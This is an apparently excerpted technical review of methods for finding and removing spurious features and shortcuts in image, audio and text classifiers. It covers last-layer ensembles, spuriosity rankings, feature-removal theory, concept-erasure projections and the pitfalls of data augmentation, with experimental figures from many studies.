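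However, this is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so a rise from 30 to 36 points amounts to three pictures. Across all classes, the watermark lowered accuracy by 25.4 points with no edits, 25.9 with texture edits and 25.0 with background edits.

### A separate last layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, a method for correcting several known shortcuts at once. The developer makes one set of edited pictures for each shortcut. All the pictures go through the same network, but each set trains its own last layer so that the edits don't interfere with each other. The original pictures train another last layer. A separate classifier learns to recognise which kind of edit a picture has had.

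For a new picture x, the method combines the scores as

score(x) = Σ P(d | x) · score_d(x)

where d is a type of edit or "no edit", P(d | x) is how likely the further classifier considers it, and score_d comes from the matching last layer. If a picture looks as if someone has changed its texture, the last layer trained on texture edits counts most. The further classifier has to detect the shortcuts to do its job, so the researchers prevent its training from changing the shared network.

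On UrbanCars, accuracy was 96.7% on the usual mix and dropped by 2.1 points with an unusual background, 2.7 with an unusual object and 5.9 with both. On ImageNet, the carton gain fell to 10 points, the texture loss to 61.0 and the background loss to 3.8. A single last layer trained on all the edits did worse, with a carton gain of 18 points, a texture loss of 66.8 and a background loss of 5.1.

This good result depends on a complete list of the types of shortcut. The method doesn't need a label for every picture, but someone has to design an edit for each type of shortcut. On UrbanCars, the edits also required outlines of the cars and objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may strengthen shortcuts that aren't on the list, and they recommend looking for shortcuts before applying it.

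### Whether heat maps reveal an unsuspected shortcut

Inspecting the model's explanations can reveal unwanted features that are missing from the list. This worked for the sugar beet images because the unwanted feature was outside the leaf. The carton watermark was harder to notice because it covered the carton itself, and Li and colleagues suggest this may be why earlier researchers missed it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this more systematically in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays and on dog photographs in which one class had a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Someone who suspected the tag could find it in heat maps of pictures that contained it. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

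The heat maps also gave false alarms. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. For the dog pictures, gradient heat maps scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A person who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants that the classifier might use a spurious feature. The table gives the median answers.

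| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but the median stayed at the middle of the scale. The only people who clearly rejected the model were those who had a warning and also saw concept scores. Those scores measure how much the network depends on concepts a person has specified, so they can't cover a concept nobody has thought of.

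Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this, arguing that explanations often contain information people can't see about a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether a network relied on a planted cue, then tested it on networks it hadn't seen. When the cue was a small square, the classifier was right 79.9% of the time with heat maps and 88.7% with influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

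But for each cue, the classifier had learned from 70 networks that relied on it and 70 that didn't. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut has no such examples. The result is a reason to build better tools for reading explanations, but it doesn't show that anyone can already find an unsuspected shortcut this way.

### Ranking pictures by their spurious features

A more promising approach gives people a short list of candidates to judge. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used a network trained to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors, because the features it learns are easier for people to recognise. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they took the five features that contributed most to the class's score. People looked at the pictures that activated each feature most strongly, together with heat maps, and decided whether the feature was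 part of the class. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, spread over 357 classes.

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. A feature that responds to flowers is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies.

The researchers then ranked the pictures within each class by

spuriosity(x) = average of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where the average is over the spurious features of that class. Here rᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i responds to picture x, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses within the class. An otter in water ranks high and an otter on land ranks low. The bottom of the ranking therefore supplies real pictures that break the correlation, without anyone editing or collecting more.

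All 89 models tested were less accurate on the lowest-ranked pictures, usually by 10 to 30 points. The models also tended to have trouble with the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. A list of shortcuts found with one network can therefore be useful for others trained on the same data. When the researchers retrained the last layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-ranked pictures per class, the accuracy gap between high- and low-ranked pictures fell below 5 points, but overall accuracy dropped by 1 to 3 points.

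Wang and colleagues also used the method to find features in CelebA that responded to faces and seemed to follow race, which could lead a classifier to mislabel blond people with brown skin. This standard test set usually treats gender as the spurious feature and doesn't cover race. But a person sees only five features per class, so a shortcut outside those five stays off the list.

### Having other models suggest names

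Language models can now describe candidate features in words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) do this for sounds in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. Their program silences short segments of a recording to find which ones most affect the classifier's answer, and keeps the top tenth. Six audio models describe the segments that were kept. A language model then looks for descriptions that recur within a class, and keeps a concept if at least three of the six support it.

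They tested this on five classifiers, each trained with a second sound accompanying one class. The table gives each classifier's balanced accuracy on tests with and without the second sound. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to recordings of that class and to all other recordings combined.

| Class and accompanying sound | With it | Without it | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
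| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

The first four classifiers had learned their shortcuts, and the program clearly named three of them. For the fourth, it gave "continuous sound", which would at least tell someone what to listen for. The dog classifier hadn't learned to use the clock, and the program correctly didn't mention it. But the program produced some odd concepts, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for dogs, so a person would still have to check its suggestions. Five classifiers are too few to estimate how often it would miss a shortcut.

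In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for unexpected associations in models that match pictures with text. They caption every picture in a collection, then compare how often each thing appears in the model's top search results with how often it appears in the whole collection. When they searched a set of portraits for "good", one model returned a disproportionate number of smiling faces.

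The captions can be biased without reversing the result. If the captioning model mentions a feature with probability α when it is present and β when it is absent, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) · true difference

so the direction is right whenever α is greater than β. The formula also shows what the method can't find. If captions never mention a slight blur, α and β are both zero, and the blur never appears on the list.

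Other methods start from a model's mistakes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), GPT-4o suggests which spurious feature caused an error, and people check and refine the suggestion. Alavi has a language model compare captions of pictures that are difficult for a classifier with captions of pictures it confidently gets right. Alavi's program then edits each suspected feature and measures how much the classifier's score changes.

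This found both cues in UrbanCars. The corrected classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% when it used exact edits from a library made for these datasets, compared with 80.5% for group DRO and 20.0% for ordinary training. With edits from an image generator, its accuracy was only 72.0%. Many of the generated edits didn't really change the background, so in this case naming the features was easier than editing them.

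Shortcuts can also hide each other during the search. In the experiment with eight cues, one method changed a single cue and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. It found nothing in three of five runs, because the other cues kept the answer the same. Measuring the change in the score instead found all eight. In one run on the birds with watermarks, the search found the watermark only after the background was corrected. A developer should therefore search again after each correction.

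### Correcting a model without a list

In *MiMu*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to reduce several shortcuts without naming any. They first train a model with an extra penalty for being confidently wrong. They then train a second model of the same design on the first one's answers and the labels. During this training, they hide a random 10–20% of the second model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input counts. This is meant to stop the model from depending on one small region. They also keep the remaining weights close to those of the first model.

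They tested it on a nine-class version of ImageNet with added watermarks. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.2% with misleading backgrounds, from 73.6% to 80.4% with misleading watermarks, and from 74.2% to 78.7% with both. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 98%. Unlike in UrbanCars, accuracy did not fall on any of the three tests, but the gains were modest.

The results for text were more mixed. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and the shortcut was to say yes if they share many words. On a difficult test set, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% for pairs with different meanings but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% for pairs with the same meaning. Some of the improvement may come from answering "no" more often.

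No method of this kind can work in every case. Alavi points out that the training data may not determine which feature is reliable, as with the perfectly matched bird pictures.

When edits are easy to make, a developer can also make many different kinds without first finding out which ones matter. Alavi tried this on natural language inference, using a test set designed to expose shortcuts such as relying on shared words. Ordinary training scored 59.0%, the best method for selecting among the 12 available kinds of rewriting scored 62.8%, and training on all 12 scored 64.7%. But on the birds with watermarks, random edits gave a worst-group accuracy of only 76.3%, compared with 98.2% for edits that the program had selected and checked. One edit in the library used for the random edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label.

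## What happens when the named feature is the wrong one

A list of unwanted features can also do harm by including features that shouldn't be on it. The task may need the feature, as a wildlife classifier needs the habitat. Or the feature may be irrelevant, but a model trained without it may make worse guesses about cases missing from its training data. Even when the right feature is named, the method for removing it may remove something else too.

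A developer can't tell from the accuracy score alone whether the core features are too weak on their own, the removal damaged them, or the training data are too thin, because all three can lower accuracy. An article from Stanford AI Lab recommends more informative inputs, such as sharper photographs, for weak core features, a more accurate removal method for damaged ones, and more varied data when the training data are too thin.

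### Features the task needs

Negation words such as "not" are a standard example of a spurious feature in natural language inference, because they appear so often in contradictions. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that negation words are very different from a feature such as a director's name in a film review. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is a positive review whoever directed the film. But if the premise is that a sum grows over time and the hypothesis is that it will not grow, nobody can tell whether this is a contradiction without seeing the word "not".

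They describe the difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if someone replaced the feature with something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the first example's label. Both probabilities are low for a director's name. For "not" in contradictions, necessity is high but sufficiency is low, so a model should use the word together with the other words rather than alone.

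Word overlap is similar. It is often necessary for an inference, but it isn't sufficient. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked" or "doctor" to "guard" in the second sentence breaks the inference, while changing "The actor" to "An actor" doesn't. "The doctor paid the actor" also repeats words from the first sentence but doesn't follow from it.

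The invariance condition of Veitch and colleagues, that changing the spurious feature must not change the output, is therefore the wrong goal for such features. Some researchers have argued that in language tasks every simple correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts this with the usual causal view, in which a correlation is spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation.

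Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of deleting an irrelevant feature and a necessary one from RoBERTa's activations. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some of the sentence pairs in MNLI, mostly neutral ones. The necessary feature was word overlap. They deleted each feature with the repeated projections that Ravfogel and colleagues had used to delete gender. Deleting "!!" had little effect on accuracy, but deleting word overlap caused a large drop in accuracy for the group it affected most.

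Balancing the data was less harmful, but it didn't make the model treat all examples alike. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on pairs with high overlap, with equal numbers of each label, it did poorly on pairs with low overlap. They found no large difference when they ran the same test with "!!". RoBERTa likely struggled with low overlap because the two kinds of pair require different knowledge. With high overlap, the model may only need to know that "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing, while with low overlap it may need to know that northern Canada is cold.

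The model also still represented word overlap after balancing, which makes sense if it needs that information. Balancing is therefore better than deletion in one respect when a developer isn't sure they've named the right feature, because the model can keep using the feature in combination with others.

### Limiting a feature instead of removing it

Some features are useful in one example and misleading in another. A film review may include the rating "8/10" even though the text is mostly negative. In another review, the text may be ambiguous, and the rating is the best clue to the writer's opinion. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, propose estimating how much such a feature should matter and training the model to match the estimate. One version of their method adds this penalty to the loss:

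λ · (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)²

Here f(X, 1) is the model's output with the feature present, f(X, 0) is its output with the feature absent and the rest of the text unchanged, and τ is the effect the feature should have. Naming a feature as unwanted amounts to setting τ to 0. In their experiments, Bansal and Sharma instead used data augmentation, adding or removing the feature in copies of the training examples and changing the labels more often when τ was larger.

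Estimating τ is difficult because a review with a high rating usually also contains a lot of praise. An ordinary classifier g may credit the rating with part of the effect of the praise. Bansal and Sharma start from g's estimate and add a correction:

τ ≈ average of (g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)) + average of α · (Y − g(X, T))

Y is the true label, T is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and Y − g(X, T) is the classifier's error. The weight α is largest for examples where the feature is unexpected. When the feature was the word "kill", two comments that used it in otherwise fairly peaceful text got weights of about 6.1, while two that used it alongside other violent language got less than 2. Examples without the feature get negative weights.

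In one test with an artificial feature whose true effect was 0.5, this estimate was off by about 0.015, while the classifier's own estimate was off by 0.17. It failed, with an error of 0.16, when the model was smaller and the feature almost always appeared in the same kind of text.

The next table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews with ratings, grouped by whether the verdict is positive or negative and whether the review includes a high rating.

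| Training | All reviews | Average of the four groups | Negative reviews with a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 56.3% | 5.8% |
| Rating deleted | 78.7% | 76.8% | 79.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.3% | 73.4% | 55.6% |
| Effect set to the estimate | 89.4% | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| Effect set to 0 | 89.3% | 68.0% | 33.3% |

Deleting the rating lowered overall accuracy by ten points, while both versions of the new method preserved accuracy. But setting the effect to zero worked better than using the estimate, so estimating the effect brought no benefit here. The estimate, about 0.53, also seems too high. It implies that adding a high rating would raise the chance of a positive verdict by about 53 percentage points with the rest of the review unchanged. Bansal and Sharma acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for these reviews.

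Setting the effect to zero didn't fully remove it either. That model was right on only a third of the negative reviews with high ratings, compared with 79.4% for the model that never saw the ratings. On a set of online comments with "kill" as the feature, overall accuracy was slightly higher with the estimate (79.7%) than with zero (78.9%).

### Why removing an irrelevant feature can hurt

A developer can correctly name a feature as irrelevant, remove it cleanly and still get a less accurate model. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear regression with fewer training examples than features, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as research on gradient descent suggests it often does.

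Suppose the right answer is always y = z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are core features. The training set has one example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and y = 1. The model learns to answer z₁, because any weight on z₂ would increase the sum of squared weights without improving the fit.

Now add a spurious feature, s = z₁ + 0.5·z₂. It contains no information beyond the core features. In the training example, s is 1, so the model can put a weight of 0.5 on z₁ and 0.5 on s. The sum of squares drops from 1 to 0.5, and the model's answer becomes

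0.5·z₁ + 0.5·(z₁ + 0.5·z₂) = z₁ + 0.25·z₂

This is closer to the truth than z₁ alone. If the spurious feature is s = z₁ − 0.5·z₂ instead, the same calculation gives z₁ − 0.25·z₂, which is further from the truth.

| | s = z₁ + 0.5·z₂ | s = z₁ − 0.5·z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Rule learned with s | z₁ + 0.25·z₂ | z₁ − 0.25·z₂ |
| Rule learned without s | z₁ | z₁ |
| Answer with s when z₁ = z₂ = 1 (truth: 2) | 1.25 | 0.75 |
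| Answer without s | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of deleting s | Error rises | Error falls |

The training example is identical in both columns, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 1, so the developer can't determine from the training data whether deleting s will help. That depends on how s relates to z₂, which didn't vary in training. For s = z₁ + b·z₂, deleting s raises the error whenever b is between 0 and 4.

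With more features, deletion can help one group and hurt another. In an example by Khani and Liang, the truth is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the one training example has z₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The model with s learns the correct weight of 2 on z₂ but −2 on z₃. Deleting s sets both weights to 0, which hurts groups that vary mostly in z₂ and helps groups that vary mostly in z₃.

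Deleting the spurious feature s can raise error even when the data are balanced so that s is unrelated to the label. Khani and Liang prove that for almost any list of labels and spurious values, including balanced ones, there are core features for a training set and two test sets, all with that same list, such that deleting s raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other. This is possible because the effect of deleting s also depends on the core features, while balance describes only how s relates to the label.

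They also show how deleting one spurious feature can increase reliance on another, the effect Li and colleagues found in UrbanCars. With the same truth and training example, let the spurious features be s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The model puts a weight of 2/3 on each. Deleting s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1 and moves the model's total weight on z₂, which should be 2, from −2 to −3.

### What removal did to faces and comments

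Khani and Liang tested removing a spurious feature, using 1,000 labelled photographs from CelebA. A small network predicted whether the person in each photograph was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate yes-or-no input for whether the person was wearing earrings. They either gave the network this input or left it out.

| | Everyone | Neither | Earrings only | Lipstick only | Both |
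|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 100% | 52.0% | 3.4% | 28.8% | 15.8% |
| Accuracy with the entry | 83.5% | 85.4% | 33.3% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy without the entry | 82.5% | 82.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% | 84.1% |

Leaving the entry out lowered average accuracy by one point but raised accuracy on people who wore only earrings by almost 26 points, so the removal succeeded by the usual measure, worst-group accuracy. The network with the entry also relied on it heavily, since its accuracy dropped to 66.7% when the researchers set the entry to whichever value was worse for each photograph.

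These results don't clearly distinguish the effect in the regression from an ordinary loss of useful information. Earrings and lipstick were similarly correlated in the test photographs, so the entry was a useful hint for a network that couldn't recognise lipstick reliably. In another test with pairs of digits, the difference in accuracy shrank as the training set grew, which fits both explanations.

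Removing a second spurious feature had a small effect. Removing hair colour while keeping the earrings entry lowered accuracy on people with only earrings from 37.0% to 33.3%. Overall accuracy under the worst choice of entry fell from 68.5% to 66.7%.

For toxic comment detection, they replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a placeholder. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, and accuracy varied less between comments with different terms. But among comments that had contained "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Similarly, the gradient penalty led a skin classifier to miss more cancers.

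Part of this loss may come from naming the wrong feature. Khani and Liang found that some comments were toxic when they mentioned one identity but not another, so the identity term sometimes mattered. They also found biased labels, such as a "toxic" label on a comment that only said a user was gay. In that case, the term helps a model predict the label but shouldn't affect its answer.

### Keeping the guesses without the feature

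Khani and Liang propose a remedy called robust self-training. The developer first trains a model with the spurious feature and uses that model to label many unlabelled examples. They then remove the feature and train a second model on both the original and the newly labelled examples.

In the small regression with s = z₁ + 0.5·z₂, an unlabelled example might have z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1. The first model labels it 0.25. The second model must fit this label without s, so it learns z₁ + 0.25·z₂, the same rule as before, except that changing s no longer changes its answer. But with s = z₁ − 0.5·z₂, the second model would learn the harmful rule z₁ − 0.25·z₂ in the same way, because robust self-training preserves the first model's guesses whether they are good or bad.

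On CelebA, this raised average accuracy from 82.5% to 83.2%, while accuracy on people with only earrings stayed about the same, at 58.7%. On the toxic comments, it recovered about half of the lost point. Khani and Liang think the problems with identity terms and labels account for some of the rest, and adding unlabelled comments can't fix those problems.

A more recent proof seems at first to contradict their findings. Let h be a model that uses a spurious feature, and h̄ the same model with its output averaged over the values of that feature. If the feature adds nothing to what the core features reveal about the answer, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows that

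error of h = error of h̄ + average of (h − h̄)²

So relying on the feature can only add error. But h̄ is the original model with one influence averaged out. Khani and Liang instead compared the original with a model retrained from scratch, whose other weights could also change. In their linear setting, robust self-training produces a model equivalent to h̄, which keeps the original model's other guesses. The 2026 paper also notes that the features it studied don't fully meet the condition, because they carry some information that remains valid.

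### When the method deletes the wrong thing

Each step of repeated projection deletes the direction that a *probe* (a simple classifier) uses to predict the concept from the activations. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this direction can include features the task needs, even when the probe could have predicted the concept perfectly without them.

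Suppose a network represents each biography with two numbers. The first is positive for nurses and negative for professors, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. The second number alone is enough to tell the women from the men, but a probe that separates them by the widest possible margin may also use the first.

| Biography | Profession, gender | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
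| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse, stronger gender cues | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Female professor | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male professor | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male professor, stronger gender cues | (−1, −2) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

If a probe uses only gender, the closest biographies are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. If a probe gives both numbers equal weight, the distance is 1.4, so training favors this second probe. Deleting the second probe's direction turns (a, b) into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

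Before the deletion, a classifier that uses only the first number classifies all six professions correctly. Afterwards it gets two right and two wrong, and it has no information about the other two. The deletion also makes the first number depend on gender, so a classifier that previously ignored gender now uses it.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe trained to leave the widest gap between classes will use task features whenever those features also predict the concept among the examples closest to the boundary. Repeating the deletion can do more damage, because each step removes more of the activations and can eventually destroy all useful information.

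They checked this with classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, because each was trained only on examples with the same value of the concept. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. But when the concept and the task label were correlated in the data used for removal, repeated projection reduced a classifier for sentence pairs to random guessing and two classifiers for tweets to below 60% accuracy.

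Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a dataset with made-up correlations, stopping when accuracy first dropped would have left a classifier that depended on the unwanted concept more than the original did. Adversarial training also made a clean classifier start using the concept.

In the main tests of repeated projection, Kumar and colleagues left the final classifier unchanged after each deletion. Retraining the classifier could help it adapt to the new activations but couldn't restore deleted information. Their results are probably less of a problem for directions learned from text in which the concept and the task vary separately, such as the autoencoder directions that Marks and colleagues used.

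A later method lets the developer name something to keep as well as something to delete. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, call it SPLICE. If Σxz describes how the activations vary with the unwanted concept and Σxy how they vary with the task label, SPLICE looks for a projection P with

P·Σxz = 0 and P·Σxy = Σxy

and changes the activations as little as possible otherwise. This can't work if the two always match perfectly, because P would then have to delete and keep the same direction.

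One experiment used SPLICE on Llama language models to remove stereotypes about professions, such as that plumbers are men, but keep facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. The table gives the factor by which each kind of information multiplied the models' odds of "he" over "she", where 1 means no effect. LEACE is an earlier deletion method designed to change the activations as little as possible.

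| Model | Information | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Fact | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Fact | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Both methods removed the stereotype. SPLICE kept more of the factual information, though not exactly, since the effect of facts grew in one model and shrank in the other. Holstege and colleagues also prove that if a developer retrains a linear final layer without regularization, all methods that delete the same directions give the same predictions. SPLICE can therefore help only when the developer leaves the final layer fixed or retrains it with regularization.

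### Edits that change the right answer

Data augmentation can cause the same error as masking the wrong feature. A developer who adds copies of sentences with "not" removed and keeps the original labels teaches the model that negation is irrelevant. *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation* (2017) observes that many practical methods assume an edit never changes the label, and that this assumption is often false.

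In a natural language inference example from *FlipDA* (2021), an automatic method replaced "Lake Titicaca" with "Lake Havasu". The hypothesis no longer followed from the premise, but the pair kept its old label. In another pair, the method deleted the word "rabies", which the hypothesis depended on. Training two language models on edits from one such program lowered their accuracy by a few percentage points.

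Swapping identity terms can also change the right answer. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) points out that a harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic if it mentions "white power" instead. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes small edits that turn one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. A model trained to ignore every change of that size would still label that 3 as an 8.

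A wrong edit is easier to correct than a wrong mask. An edited example has a label, which a person can read and change. When *FlipDA* corrected the labels of the edited pairs, accuracy improved considerably. The pairs then taught the model which changes matter. A mask only marks a feature as irrelevant, so the developer can remove it but can't use it to teach the model when the feature matters.

Edited examples can do harm even when their labels are right. *WeMix* (2020) shows theoretically that training on augmented data can produce a worse model than training on the original data if the edited examples are too different from real ones. The harm may also affect only some classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) found that weakening random cropping for a few ImageNet classes improved accuracy on the classes that strong cropping had harmed.

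### Checking a name before using it

How well a feature predicts the label doesn't show whether the feature is spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that some spurious visual features in a dataset of emotional expressions were about as informative about the label as the expressions were. For words, a better test is whether the word should help determine the label if everything else stays the same (*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, 2020). In film reviews, "masterpiece" passes this test but "Spielberg" doesn't.

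When it isn't obvious whether the task needs the feature, a developer can remove or replace the feature in a sample of examples and ask people to label the results without seeing the old labels. The share of labels that change is an estimate of the probability of necessity. If labels change often, the task needs the feature. If none change in 100 randomly chosen examples, the true rate is probably below 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce at least one change about 95% of the time. Joshi and colleagues suggest using a language model to fill in the replacements, although people still have to judge them.

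A developer can automate more of this. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model propose shortcuts and write a short program to detect each one in a text. Another model edits the feature out, and a third checks that the correct label hasn't changed. If a classifier's prediction changes anyway, the method counts the feature as a shortcut that the classifier uses. In a human check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

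The editing test caught features that statistics alone would have wrongly named as unwanted. On two sets of film reviews, the statistical tests picked out words that express sentiment, which is what the task is about. The editing test rejected all 13 features that had enough examples to test. For sentence pairs, it confirmed nine of ten proposed features for BERT but only six for RoBERTa.

However, this check can fail to detect that the task needs a feature. It discards edits that change the right label, so it tests a feature such as word overlap only in examples where removing it leaves the label unchanged. This may be why deleting the confirmed features with LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. A developer should also look at how many edits the checker rejected, since many rejections would suggest that the task needs the feature.

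The risk is similar with preference data for language models. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the statistical part of their method on RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers. In the safety section, apologetic refusals almost perfectly predicted which answer was preferred. A developer who named these refusals as a shortcut on this evidence alone might remove a behaviour that the data were supposed to teach, since refusing is sometimes the right answer.

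Labels can also be misleading. Bansal and Sharma estimated how much individual words affected the toxicity label in a set of online comments. The effect of "guys" was close to zero, as it should be, but "gay" had a larger effect (0.22) than "racist" (0.15). They suggest that this may reflect bias in the labels. A developer who limited the effect of "gay" to its estimated value would preserve any such bias, so a person still has to decide what the effect should be.

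To check a removal method, Kumar and colleagues recommend the test with a clean classifier. They also propose a score for the corrected model,

|1 − A / A*|

where A is its accuracy on examples that break the correlation, and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. If the corrected model scores 60% and the clean one 80%, the result is 0.25. A result near 0 means that the correction has brought the model close to one that never used the concept.

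None of these checks can show whether removing an irrelevant feature will make the model's other guesses worse. In the small regression, the training data were the same whether removing the feature helped or hurt. To find out, the developer would need at least one labelled example in which z₂ varies, and adding that example to the training set would let the model learn the right rule with or without s.
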